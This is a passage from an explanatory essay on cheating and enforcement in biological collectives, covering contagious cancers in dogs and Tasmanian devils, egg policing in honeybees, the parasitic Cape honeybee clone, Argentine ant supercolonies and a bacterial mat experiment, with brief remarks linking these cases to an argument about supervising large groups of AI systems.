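Nearly every cancer dies with the animal it arose in, which limits what its cells can gain. A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading to new hosts as living cells. The oldest known is the canine transmissible venereal tumour, which passes between dogs when they mate. Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, compared DNA from 546 of these tumours from around the world and found that all descend from the cells of a single dog that lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago, probably in Asia.

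Neither the single-cell bottleneck nor germline sequestration can stop such a lineage, because it doesn't need to pass through an egg or sperm to spread. It is a cheater from a different founder, like the foreign nuclei that enter a fungus when colonies fuse. The mammalian immune system is a strong defence because it normally attacks cells whose surface proteins differ from the body's own, as it does after a transplant, and this is probably why contagious cancers are rare. The dog tumour at first displays few of these proteins, which helps it avoid attack, but many dogs eventually fight it off, and it seldom kills. A tumour that leaves its host alive to mate again has more chances to spread.

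Tasmanian devils, the largest living marsupial predators, have two contagious and usually fatal cancers, which they pass on by biting one another's faces. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (Stammnitz et al., 2023) dates the origin of the first to about 1986, ten years before anyone noticed it, and that of the second to about 2011. *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations* (Cunningham et al., 2021) estimates that the number of devils fell from about 53,000 in 1996 to about 16,900 in 2020.

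Devils reject skin grafts from other devils, although researchers first suspected that they were too alike genetically to recognise one another's cells as foreign. *Reversible epigenetic down-regulation of MHC molecules by devil facial tumour disease* (Siddle et al., 2013) found that cells of the first cancer lack the surface proteins that would let the immune system identify them. The genes for these proteins are intact but inactive, and an immune signalling molecule can switch them back on.

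The devils are also evolving. *Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* (Epstein et al., 2016) compared DNA collected before and after the disease reached three populations. Two small regions of the genome had changed in the same direction in all three populations within four to six generations. Most of the genes in these regions are linked to immunity or cancer in other mammals.

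## Honeybee workers that destroy one another's eggs

Worker policing in honeybees, in which workers eat eggs laid by other workers, is the best-studied case of enforcement by peers. The bees in a hive are much less alike genetically than the cells of a body, so they show how well enforcement can hold a large group together when kinship is weak.

### Sons, brothers and nephews

Honeybee workers can have sons without mating because in bees, ants and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains that this way of determining sex creates unusual family relationships. A male has only one set of chromosomes, which he gets from his mother, and every sperm carries all of it.

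Under Hamilton's rule, a worker's interest in a male depends on how closely she is related to him, measured as the probability that he carries a copy of any given gene of hers through shared descent.

- Her own son carries it with a chance of 1/2.
- The queen's son, her brother, carries it only if the worker got it from the queen (1/2) and the queen also passed it to him (1/2), so the chance is 1/4.
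- The son of a full sister is more likely to carry it. If the gene came from the father, the sister certainly has it, and she passes it on half the time. If it came from the queen, the sister has it half the time. The total is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.
- The son of a half-sister, who has a different father, can carry it only through the queen, so the chance is 1/8.

If the queen mates with k males who father equal shares of the workers, 1/k of a worker's nestmates are her full sisters. Her average relatedness to another worker's son is then

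0.375/k + 0.125 × (1 − 1/k) = 0.125 + 0.25/k

When the queen mates once, this is 0.375, and a worker is more closely related to her nephews than to her brothers. With two mates it is 0.25, the same as for brothers. With twelve it is about 0.146. On grounds of relatedness, workers should therefore destroy one another's eggs when k is more than 2. (Some biologists use figures twice as large for all these males, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

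Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. A worker does best by having her own sons, second best by raising the queen's sons, and worst by raising other workers' sons. She therefore gains both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs.

The queen gains from destroying workers' eggs however often she has mated, because she is related by 1/2 to her own sons but only by 1/4 to her workers' sons. In the lecture *Male Production*, Ratnieks explains why policing by the queen is not enough in a large colony. In a bumblebee nest or a small wasp nest, the queen can find and eat many of the workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them. A honeybee queen cannot watch up to 50,000 workers, but the workers can watch each other, because the number of bees that can find eggs grows with the number that might lay them.

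### How quickly the eggs disappear

The biologist Francis Ratnieks predicted worker policing in honeybees in 1988, and Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction a year later. They collected worker-laid eggs from colonies without a queen and queen-laid eggs from colonies with one. They used forceps to move both kinds into the large cells where bees raise males, then put the comb into another colony with a queen. A grid that only workers could pass through kept that colony's queen away from the comb.

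Many of the worker-laid eggs were gone within an hour. According to the counts in Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) were left after 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%). A worker-laid egg was therefore about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid one, which makes policing 98.5% effective. Much of the loss of queen-laid eggs probably came from the handling rather than policing. When researchers later left queen-laid eggs undisturbed, workers removed only 9.6% of those in male cells over two days, and the queen replaced most of the missing ones.

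The few males that workers produce are hard to tell from the queen's sons. In the 1980s Kirk Visscher told them apart using a recessive gene that makes bees pale. He used queens with two copies of the gene that had mated with normal males. All the queens' sons were pale, but the workers carried only one copy, so half of their sons were dark. After adjusting for the workers' pale sons, he counted 37 workers' sons among 28,980 males, or 0.13%.

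This figure could mean that workers hardly ever lay, or that they lay often and almost all the eggs disappear. To find out, Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, identified the mothers of newly laid eggs. A new egg contains its mother's version of an enzyme, and he used colonies in which most workers carried a version that their queen lacked. Workers had laid an estimated 2.75% of the male eggs in combs left in the hive for up to two hours, but 0.29% in combs left for 16 hours.

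Visscher also put worker-laid eggs into two of these colonies and counted them every 15 minutes. About 2.6% vanished per minute, so half were gone in 27 minutes. From these figures, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs. The estimate is rough, because only 12 of the 1,950 eggs carried a marker that ruled out the queen as the mother, and anything from about 4% to 14% would fit the data. But it agrees with the other evidence. If workers lay 7.4% of the male eggs and each of those eggs is 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen's, about 0.12% of adult males should be workers' sons, which is almost exactly the share found with the colour marker.

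Very few workers lay these eggs. Visscher calculated that less than 0.01% of workers, or fewer than four in a colony of 40,000, could have laid them all.

### Whether policing discourages laying

A worker gains little by laying if almost every worker-laid egg dies. She is related to her son by 0.5, but with a relative survival of 1.5% the egg is worth only 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075 to her, while a brother she helps to raise is worth 0.25. The models of Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) show that effective policing can therefore cause selection to favour workers that don't lay at all. This would explain the scarcity of laying workers in the hive better than kinship does, because the average relatedness among honeybee workers with twelve fathers is only about 0.29.

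Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested the idea on the ten species that had enough data, nine wasps and the honeybee. For each species, they compared how effectively the colony policed worker-laid eggs with the percentage of workers that had active ovaries. In the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, policing was 41% effective and 32% of workers had active ovaries. In the honeybee, the figures were 98% and 0.07%. The other species mostly lay between these extremes. The correlation was very strong (−0.94) and remained when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry.

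Species with more closely related workers had more laying workers, whereas we would expect fewer if kinship made workers refrain from laying. The finding fits the model of policing from the first section, in which enforcement evolves most easily where relatedness is low. Worker relatedness and policing were negatively correlated across the ten species, although the evidence for this link was weaker.

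When a colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, policing normally stops, and workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies out. The share of workers with active ovaries rises to 36% in the honeybee and from 1% to 30% in the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*. It does not rise in *Polistes chinensis*, where policing was weak even with a queen. Among queenless colonies, species with higher relatedness had fewer laying workers. So relatedness does restrain workers, but policing has the larger effect wherever a queen is present.

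This evidence is not conclusive. Ten species is a small sample, and losing a queen changes more than policing, since her scent disappears and there are no more queen-laid eggs to raise. But the results are hard to explain without some role for enforcement. Bees that hold back only because they are kin should not start laying in such numbers just because the policing has stopped.

Policing can continue when it no longer helps anyone. Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, describe a colony that kept policing after it lost its queen for good. Over 12% of its workers had active ovaries and they laid many eggs, but the colony kept removing the eggs, which wasted its last chance to produce males.

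### Relatedness or efficiency

If the relatedness argument is right, workers should police when their queen has mated with more than two males and otherwise let each other lay. Some species fit this pattern. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only in colonies whose queen has mated more than once. Bumblebee queens usually mate once, and *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce most of the males in that species.

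But many species do not fit this rule. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, gathered genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps in which workers can lay. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Across all 50 species, there was no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced, and the slight trend was opposite to the predicted direction. The European hornet is a clear exception, because its queen usually mates once but its workers still police one another.

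Hammond and Keller propose that workers police mainly because unchecked laying makes the colony less productive. Laying workers spend time producing eggs and fighting over rank instead of finding food and tending the young. They may also lay more male eggs than the colony can raise, or replace the queen's female eggs with their own.

Whether workers gain from policing depends on how many times the queen mated and how much unchecked laying reduces the colony's output. Suppose half the young that a colony raises to reproduce are queens and half are males. If the queen mated once, a worker is related by 0.75 to each new queen and by 0.25 to each brother, an average of 0.5. If all the males were workers' sons instead, the average would rise to 0.5625. Workers would still gain from policing if unchecked laying cut the colony's output by more than about 11%. If the queen had mated twice, any loss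 of output would be enough. With twelve mates, relatedness favours policing so strongly that workers would gain even if policing cut output by up to about 19%.

Biologists disagree about how much honeybee colonies lose when workers lay eggs. Visscher thought the loss was probably small compared with what a worker gains from a son. Few researchers have measured the loss directly, so the efficiency argument depends largely on indirect evidence.

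Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied to Hammond and Keller with a larger comparison of 109 species, which Ratnieks summarises in his lecture. Among the 41 species with data on policing behaviour, worker policing occurred in all 7 where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 where they were not. Among the 90 species with data on the parentage of males, workers' sons made up on average 0.14% of males where relatedness favoured policing and 14% where it favoured laying by workers.

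The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 7 of Hammond and Keller's 50 species had workers that were more closely related to the queen's sons, and the simplest version of their test, which sorted species into two groups, rested on just three independent evolutionary comparisons. Such a test could easily miss a real effect of relatedness. The larger study also confirms their observation that workers produce few males even where kinship favours it, with an average of 14%. Part of the reason is that in about nine out of ten of those species, the queen polices the workers by destroying their eggs or attacking those that lay them.

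Relatedness predicts quite well which species have worker policing, but much less well how many males the workers produce. Common wasp workers are related to one another by an average of 0.51, so they are almost equally related to their nephews and their brothers. Yet their policing is close to perfect, so something other than relatedness must favor it.

### Whether the eggs are simply bad

A more basic objection is that workers remove the eggs to clean the nest, not to police one another. Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004), in *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees*, argued that workers' sons are rare because worker-laid eggs are less viable than queen-laid eggs. On this view, the eggs that workers remove would die anyway.

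Worker-laid eggs may well be of lower quality. In the common wasp, 68% of them hatched, compared with 82% of queen-laid eggs. But that difference is too small to explain why genetic tests found no workers' sons in Wenseleers and Ratnieks's sample of 171 adult males. By the estimates in their data, workers lay between 21% and 29% of the male eggs in that species. If hatching rates were the only cause of loss, we would expect 18% to 25% of adult males to be workers' sons, or roughly 30 to 40 of the 171.

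Worker-laid honeybee eggs are also viable, at least in some circumstances. A colony that has lost its queen can raise thousands of males from them before it dies out, so the eggs that disappear within an hour in a colony with a queen are unlikely to be dead. Poor viability could still explain part of the loss, but not why worker-laid eggs do so much better once the queen is gone. It may also have helped policing to evolve, since a worker loses less by destroying a weak egg.

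### Colony size

In 1999 the biologist Andrew Bourke argued that larger colonies should have less conflict over reproduction. In a small colony, he reasoned, a worker has a fair chance of replacing the queen, so selection should keep workers able to reproduce. In a large colony that chance is tiny, so selection should favour workers that specialise in work.

Ratnieks's point about queens holds for many species, since queens tend to police in small colonies and workers in large ones. But Hammond and Keller found no significant link between the number of workers and the share of males that workers produce, including when they looked only at the 43 species in which relatedness favours worker reproduction. Colony size may affect who does the policing without affecting how many of the cheaters' sons survive.

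*Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* studied the Florida carpenter ant, *Camponotus floridanus*, whose colonies grow from a few workers to thousands. Workers from large colonies destroyed worker-laid eggs, while workers from young, small colonies left them alone. Relatedness cannot explain this difference, because workers stay equally related to one another as the colony grows. The difference is also a problem for the efficiency explanation, because a laying worker does the most damage to a small colony. Young colonies probably lack policing because their workers don't seem to lay eggs.

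Policing in this ant also depends on experience. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, researchers gave queenless groups of workers either worker-laid or queen-laid eggs for nine weeks. In groups given worker-laid eggs, the share of worker-laid eggs that survived a day rose from 4% to 77%. In groups given queen-laid eggs, it rose to only 24%. Workers that encounter enough worker-laid eggs come to accept them, which could allow cheating to spread if it ever became common.

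The honeybee matters to the argument about AI because it weakens the claim that supervision takes too much effort as a group grows. Honeybee colonies reach 50,000 workers with an average relatedness of about 0.3, and their policing removes nearly all the gain from cheating. Every worker that might lay is also a possible enforcer, so each bee need not do more policing as the colony grows. However, policing probably took over from kinship only later, since workers first evolved among close kin. Some ants have since formed far larger societies with very little kinship.

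### The Cape honeybee clone

Policing works only if workers can tell which eggs to destroy. In South Africa, one lineage of workers has overcome this defence and killed colonies over a large area.

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, lives in southern South Africa. Its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, which workers of other honeybees can almost never do. In a Cape worker's egg, two products of meiosis fuse and restore the double set of chromosomes, so all the daughter's genes come from her mother.

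Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) explain in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)* that Cape honeybee workers are as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to queen-laid ones, which removes the usual reason for policing, or destroying other workers' eggs. They transferred eggs into three Cape colonies that had queens, and found the first known honeybee colony that did not police. Other Cape colonies police even without this reason, which is some of the best evidence that policing also benefits a colony by keeping it productive.

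In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybees to northern South Africa, where people keep another subspecies, the African honeybee *Apis mellifera scutellata*. Cape workers entered the African colonies, laid eggs and eventually killed their hosts. Martin, Beekman and Wossler (2002), in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing*, report widespread deaths among the managed colonies. All the parasites descend from a single worker and are in effect one clone, though they are not quite identical because meiosis still reshuffles some of the genes passed from mother to daughter.

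In an African colony, the queen's presence normally keeps workers' ovaries inactive, and workers destroy any eggs that other workers lay. Martin and colleagues found that the parasites develop active ovaries even when the colony has a queen, and that the host workers do not destroy the parasites' eggs.

The parasites escape detection by smelling like queens. A honeybee queen's eggs seem to carry a chemical mark that worker-laid eggs lack. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, the Cape parasites copy secretions from three of the queen's glands, including the one thought to produce this mark. Host workers treat them as "false queens". Workers in a few rare lineages of ordinary honeybees, called anarchistic, do something similar. They reproduce alongside the queen and lay eggs with high levels of queen-like substances.

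The parasites may also choose where they lay. *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies*, a thesis on Cape workers, suggests that they could lay far from the queen, where her scent is weaker. In beekeepers' colonies, the parasites' young do appear first in parts of the hive away from the queen. The thesis also suggests that they could lay at times when workers remove fewer eggs, but this idea has less support. In Cape colonies, egg removal rose along with egg laying, apparently because the eggs themselves prompt workers to search for more, so a burst of laying would not go unnoticed.

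Producing daughters also lets the clone multiply inside a single colony. A worker that lays male eggs has sons, which leave the hive to mate and cannot lay eggs, so her cheating lasts for one generation there. A Cape parasite's daughters can all lay, as can their daughters. If each parasite left ten daughters, one invader would have 1,000 descendants in the third generation. Host workers feed the parasites' larvae especially well. But the parasites do little of the colony's work, so the colony dwindles and dies as they replace its foragers and nurses.

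The clone survives the death of its host colony by moving to another. Parasites can wander into neighbouring colonies, or join a swarm that has abandoned its nest and later merges with a healthy colony. They must get past the hosts' aggression and get other workers to feed them, but only a few need to succeed. Like the contagious cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils, the clone can keep reproducing after the group it exploits has died.

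The parasitic clone's members share almost all their genes, but this does not protect their hosts. The parasites are not closely related to the host colony's other workers, and they gain nothing by keeping the colony alive once they can reach another.

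## Ant supercolonies: great size with little kinship

Some ant colonies have billions of workers, far more than any beehive, yet relatedness within them is close to 0. The best-studied of these colonies belong to the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, a South American species that people have accidentally carried to every other continent with a Mediterranean climate.

An ant supercolony consists of many nests, each with several queens, and ants move freely among them. Even ants from nests too far apart to meet in nature do not fight when researchers put them together.

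### The supercolony of southern Europe

For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected about 5,000 workers from one nest at each of 33 sites along 6,004 km of coast. They put one worker from each of two sites into a small vial for ten minutes and scored the encounter from 0 (the ants ignored each other) to 5 (a prolonged fight). In 98% of the 1,151 trials, the ants either fought vigorously or showed no hostility at all.

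Three sites in eastern Spain formed one supercolony, and all the others formed a second, which ran from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were. At least one ant died in 235 of the 241 trials that paired workers from different supercolonies. Workers tap an unfamiliar ant with their antennae more often than a nestmate, so the researchers also counted taps. Workers from distant nests of one supercolony tapped each other 9.1 times in ten minutes, and workers from the same nest 9.4 times, a difference that chance could easily explain.

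Giraud and colleagues estimate that the larger supercolony has millions of nests and billions of workers. *Dynamics and genetic structure of Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) cites a ratio of about one queen to 100 workers for the species. If that holds in Europe, there are about ten million queens for every billion workers.

The same supercolony probably extends to other continents. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* reports that the main supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California probably descend from one introduction, and that their ants do not attack one another. Moffett (2012) treats them as a single society that also covers 2,800 km in Australia and 900 km in New Zealand, and suggests its Californian part alone might contain a trillion ants.

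### Odour and sterile workers

Ants recognise one another largely by smell, from a coat of waxy hydrocarbons. Vogel and colleagues found 24 of these compounds on Argentine ants, in proportions that differed between supercolonies. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* found one nest in South Africa whose ants smelled markedly different from those of every other nest in the study and fought ants from all of them.

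The ants seem to inherit most of this difference. Giraud and colleagues repeated their tests after the ants had spent 6 and 18 months in the laboratory. By 18 months, every worker had hatched there and lived under the same conditions, on the same diet. Workers from the two supercolonies still killed each other in every trial, and those from the same supercolony still tolerated each other.

A worker therefore treats any ant with the right smell as a nestmate, whether it comes from the next chamber or another country, so the supercolony avoids fighting along internal borders. In experiments that Giraud and colleagues cite, neighbouring colonies that did not fight each other ended up with more workers than those that did.

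However, ants cannot use smell to detect a cheater born in their own supercolony, because it smells like the rest of them. Argentine ant workers are sterile, so they cannot cheat by laying their own eggs, as honeybee workers can, and the colony does not need to police workers' eggs. Another kind of cheating is still possible, because a female larva can grow into either a worker or a queen. A gene that made more of its carriers into queens would gain at the expense of the workforce.

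### How little kinship there is

Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, analysed the DNA of 1,955 workers from 158 nests in four native and six introduced populations. In the five populations tested with the most genetic markers, average relatedness between nestmates was 0.009 (plausible range up to 0.021), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

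Large numbers of queens explain the low figure. Suppose that n unrelated queens, each mated once, lay equal shares of a nest's eggs. Two workers then have the same mother with a chance of 1/n, and full sisters among ants are related by 0.75, so average relatedness is

r = 0.75 / n

A relatedness of 0.009 corresponds to about 81 queens per nest. It also makes workers' help very hard to explain by kinship. If a worker's relatedness to the young she raises is 0.009, Hamilton's rule favours her help only if the benefit is more than 100 times the cost.

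How related nestmates are depends on which competitors they are compared with. Vogel and colleagues found 11 supercolonies, between 1 and 515 metres long, along a 3 km strip of land in Argentina, where the species is native. Nestmates had a relatedness of about 0 when compared with other ants in their own supercolony, but 0.304 when compared with the ants of all 11 supercolonies, which is about the same as for honeybee workers.

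Both figures are correct, because relatedness measures similarity against some wider population. The relevant population is the ants whose young compete for the same space. If a worker helps her nest raise more young, they take the place of others nearby. Her genes gain if the neighbours belong to a rival supercolony, because the displaced young are less likely to carry them. If the neighbours belong to her own supercolony, her genes gain nothing, since the displaced young are as likely to carry them as the ones she raised.

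Pedersen and colleagues estimate that Argentine ants compete over a few hundred metres, since queens do not fly to mate and most males stay close to home. An area that size often contains several supercolonies in Argentina but only one in most of southern Europe. Kin selection can therefore help to maintain cooperation in the native range, but it can do almost nothing to maintain it in the introduced range.

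Supercolonies don't always have low kinship. According to *Societies Drifting Apart*, workers within a supercolony of the yellow crazy ant, another widespread invader, are closely related.

### Why the introduced colonies grew so large

Tsutsui, Suarez and colleagues (2000), in *Reduced genetic variation and the success of an invasive species*, proposed that a few founders had brought only a small part of the species' genetic diversity with them, so their descendants smelled too much alike to tell one another apart and stopped fighting. According to Genome Biology's summary of the study, *Down with diversity* (2000), two introduced ants will still fight if they are different enough genetically, but this is much more likely in Argentina than in the United States. McDonald (2000), in the university news report *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation*, describes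 the result as a supercolony of "closely related ants" from San Diego to Ukiah in northern California. They are closely related compared with ants in Argentina, but not compared with their Californian neighbours.

The European ants do not fit this explanation well. Giraud and colleagues found that the ants had lost only 28% of the genetic variants present in a native population, which implies at least 6 to 13 founding queens. Nests within the main supercolony also differed considerably in their DNA, and ants from the more different nests were no more likely to fight. Giraud and colleagues proposed that selection had removed only the diversity in smell. Introduced ants live at high density and often meet their neighbours, so a colony whose smell is common fights less, raises more young and spreads, until nearly every colony smells the same.

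Four years later, all three researchers were among those who rejected both explanations. Pedersen and colleagues showed that native populations also form supercolonies, with nestmates just as unrelated as those abroad. Earlier studies had compared ants from several small native supercolonies with ants from one large introduced supercolony, which made the native ants look more aggressive and more closely related to their nestmates. Native and introduced supercolonies differ mainly in size. Native ones are typically 25 to 500 metres across, and Pedersen and colleagues attribute the larger ones abroad to ecological conditions that let them keep growing. Tsutsui's team was right that introduced ants are on average less genetically diverse. However, *The worldwide expansion of the Argentine ant* finds that the ranges of diversity in native and introduced supercolonies overlap greatly, and concludes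 that a single loss of diversity did not make the species invasive.

### Displacing other ants

Introduced Argentine ants have displaced most native ants from the areas they have settled in the United States, where people first noticed them in 1891, according to Genome Biology. All six introduced populations that Pedersen and colleagues studied had also replaced most of the native ants. Two of those populations were in Argentina, but outside the species' natural range.

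It is harder to say how much of this success comes from peace within the supercolony. Five of the 17 land invertebrates on a list of the world's worst invaders are ants that form supercolonies or probably do, which suggests a link. Suarez (1999) compared native and introduced Argentine ants and found the differences we would expect if reduced fighting made the ants stronger competitors. But the introduced ants also left many of their parasites and competitors behind in South America. The species forms supercolonies in its native range too, where it lives alongside many other ants without dominating them. Peace within the colony is therefore not enough by itself, but it probably lets the ants take full advantage of a place where little else holds them back.

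### The case that supercolonies decay

If workers raise unrelated young, natural selection should slowly destroy the arrangement in two ways. One is the spread of larvae that become queens instead of workers. Suppose a mutation doubles a female larva's chance of becoming a queen and has no effect on males. While the mutation is rare, its frequency grows by a factor of about 1.6 per generation. If unopposed, it would go from one in a million to common in roughly 30 generations, or about 30 years, because queens typically live for one year. The supercolony would then have too few workers to feed it.

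In reality the spread would be slower, because queens disperse on foot and a mutant would have to cross a continent nest by nest. Workers also feed the larvae, which may give them some control over how many become queens. Neither Giraud and colleagues nor Pedersen and colleagues report finding such a mutant, so the threat is still theoretical.

Supercolonies can also decay without cheaters. In a colony with one queen, a mutation that makes a worker better at finding food helps the queen produce more daughters, many of which carry it. In a large supercolony, the extra food goes to young that are no more likely than others nearby to carry the mutation, so selection does not favour it. Nor does selection remove mutations that make workers worse at their work. Vogel and colleagues point out that workers' traits would then change only through mutation and chance, and harmful changes would accumulate.

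The family tree of ants offers some indirect evidence that supercolonies tend not to last over evolutionary time. In *Unicolonial ants* (2009), Helanterä and colleagues suggested that the supercolony may be an evolutionary dead end. As *Societies Drifting Apart* summarises their case, species that form supercolonies are scattered across the tree, and none has a closest relative that also forms them. If such species lasted, some would have split into two species that both form supercolonies. The absence of such pairs suggests that supercolonies arise repeatedly on young branches, then die out or revert to ordinary colonies before the branches divide.

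This evidence depends on which species biologists have studied. Heikki Helanterä told Gibson and Krapf in *A multi-level look at the social evolution of ant supercolonies* that researchers describe new supercolonial species quite regularly. A single pair of sister species among them would weaken the argument. His review, *Supercolonies of ants* (2022), calls the ecological dominance of supercolonies clear but their long-term maintenance "enigmatic".

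### Competition between supercolonies

Supercolonial life could last much longer if supercolonies regularly replaced one another. Vogel and colleagues compared the supercolonies on their strip of land with samples from 1999 and found that only one of 12 had survived until 2005, which implies that about a third disappear each year. Workers attack queens and males from outside, so a mutant that weakened its supercolony could not easily move to a rival, as the Cape honeybee clone does, and would probably die with its supercolony. New supercolonies would come mainly from those with fewer such mutants. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this process could keep the system stable for a very long time.

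The turnover is well documented, but there is little evidence connecting it with cheating. Vogel and colleagues think selfish mutants spread too slowly to explain losses on this scale, and that rival supercolonies, other species such as fire ants, and physical disturbance are more likely causes. Selection against cheaters requires only that supercolonies with more of them disappear sooner, and nobody has measured whether they do. Helanterä argues that researchers need to follow supercolonies from beginning to end instead of concentrating on the largest.

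This protection weakens as supercolonies grow. In southern Europe, where Giraud and colleagues found only two supercolonies, a mutant could spread for a long time before competition from the other supercolony removed it. The size that makes the ants dominant may therefore also make them less stable.

In the argument about AI, the Argentine ant is evidence against the claim that large groups need members with closely aligned interests. Billions of ants cooperate although they are almost unrelated, because workers cannot reproduce and nothing in one another's smell provokes them to fight. Their cooperation may nonetheless come from closer kinship in the past, since workers first evolved in families, and small native supercolonies still compete with one another. If so, the introduced supercolonies depend on behaviour that selection no longer maintains.

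Even if supercolonies do decay, they may displace many other ants first. Most of the ants they displace live in family colonies, an arrangement that has lasted far longer. The Argentine ant replaced such ants over large areas in little more than a century, although it has since lost some of this territory. *The widespread collapse of an invasive species* (Cooling, Hartley and colleagues, 2012) found that it had disappeared from a large share of the resurveyed sites in New Zealand. We cannot tell from such losses alone whether selfish mutants, declining workers or something else caused them.

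## A bacterial experiment in which groups kept their cheaters

In nearly all the cases so far, a collective does better with fewer cheaters. In 2010 the biologists Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the first multicellular groups might instead have used their cheaters to reproduce. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested this idea with bacteria in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014).

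### Mats that sink

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* needs oxygen. In an unshaken vial of broth, the cells soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Some cells acquire a mutation that makes them overproduce a glue, so their daughters stay attached after division and form a mat on the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Making glue uses resources, but glue-makers spread because the cells below them are short of oxygen.

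Another mutation can stop a cell in the mat from making glue. The mutant still gets oxygen without using resources to make glue, so it outcompetes its neighbours. As these cheaters accumulate, the mat weakens and collapses.

The mat cannot reproduce as a group, so it would leave no new mats even without cheaters. But a cheater can live alone in the broth, and some of its descendants may mutate back into glue-makers and start a new mat. In Rainey and Kerr's proposal, the cheaters act as the germline and the mat as the soma.

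### Two life cycles

Hammerschmidt and colleagues put the bacteria through two life cycles. In both, a single glue-making cell founded each mat, which grew for six days. The researchers then spread a sample of its cells on a plate, where cheaters form smooth colonies and glue-makers form wrinkled ones. In one life cycle they moved only cheaters to a fresh vial, and in the other they moved only glue-makers. After three more days they picked one colony of the most common glue-making type to found the next mat.

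A line that kept its cheaters therefore had to mutate twice in every generation, once to stop making glue and once to start again. It died out if its mat collapsed, if the mat contained no detectable cheaters after six days, or if those cheaters did not produce glue-makers within the next three days. In a first trial with 120 lines, all died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced too few cheaters in time.

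For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line died out, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population took its place, so lines that completed the cycle reliably could spread. They ran another 120 lines in the same way but purged the cheaters. Both treatments lasted ten generations.

Keeping cheaters made survival harder. In her doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Multicellularity*, Rose (2014) reports that about five of the eight lines that kept cheaters in each population died out per generation, compared with about a third of the cheater-purging lines in the first generation.

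### What evolved

The researchers then compared the evolved lines with new glue-makers one mutation away from the original strain. To assess the success of a line, they competed it against a marked strain for one generation and measured the share of new mats it founded. To assess the success of its cells, they counted the cells in its mats after six days.

Lines that had kept their cheaters founded more new mats than the unevolved lines, but their mats contained fewer cells. Lines that had purged their cheaters improved on both measures.

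The lines that kept cheaters had become better at switching between the two types. They produced cheaters earlier and more reliably than before, and the share of mats with cheaters peaked on day six, when the researchers collected them. The cheaters grew no faster than unevolved cheaters, so they must have arisen more often.

The purged lines evolved in the opposite direction. Fewer of their mats produced cheaters, and the cheaters took longer to appear. Rose found these cheaters grew faster than unevolved ones, so their scarcity must come from a lower rate of switching. She suggests the purged lines may have evolved a lower mutation rate overall, but she did not measure it.

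In the first life cycle, a mat without smooth cells left no offspring, so producing these cheaters had become part of reproduction. They could still do damage by weakening the mat before the six days were over.

The experiment did not show that groups with cheaters would outcompete groups that purge them. The researchers never put the two kinds of line in direct competition, and they tested them against different marked strains. Hammerschmidt and colleagues instead make a claim about what can evolve. They argue that when a mat reproduces only through its glue-makers, whatever helps its cells tends to help the mat, so selection has little to act on that belongs to the group. Alternating between two types gives selection a new group trait to act on, the timing and reliability of the switch.

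### A switch made of one letter

The researchers found out how the switch worked in the most successful line. By the eleventh generation, its DNA differed from the original strain's by 53 mutations, far more than they had expected. One was in *mutS*, a gene that affects how often the bacteria mutate.

Another gene, *wspR*, promotes glue production and contains a run of seven copies of the DNA letter G. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an eighth G garbles everything after it and stops the cell from making glue. When a descendant loses the extra letter, the gene works again. Cells easily miscopy such runs, and the *mutS* mutation made these errors more common. When the researchers restored the normal *mutS*, the line switched more slowly and less reliably.

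This switch evolved in only one of the 15 populations, where it spread to all eight lines. It depended on earlier mutations that had blocked other ways of making glue. Most of the successful lines improved without it.

### What "fitness decoupling" means

Hammerschmidt and colleagues call this result fitness decoupling. They reason that a group ordinarily does well because its cells do well, but here the lines had become more successful while their cells had become less so. They interpret this as a sign that selection had begun to act on the mat and its life cycle as a single organism.

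Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) reject this interpretation in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, although Rose, Rainey and Hammerschmidt are among them. They show that cell fitness and group fitness must be equal when both are measured over the same period and in the same environment, once the mix of group sizes has settled. The 2014 researchers counted new mats over a full life cycle but cells over only part of one.

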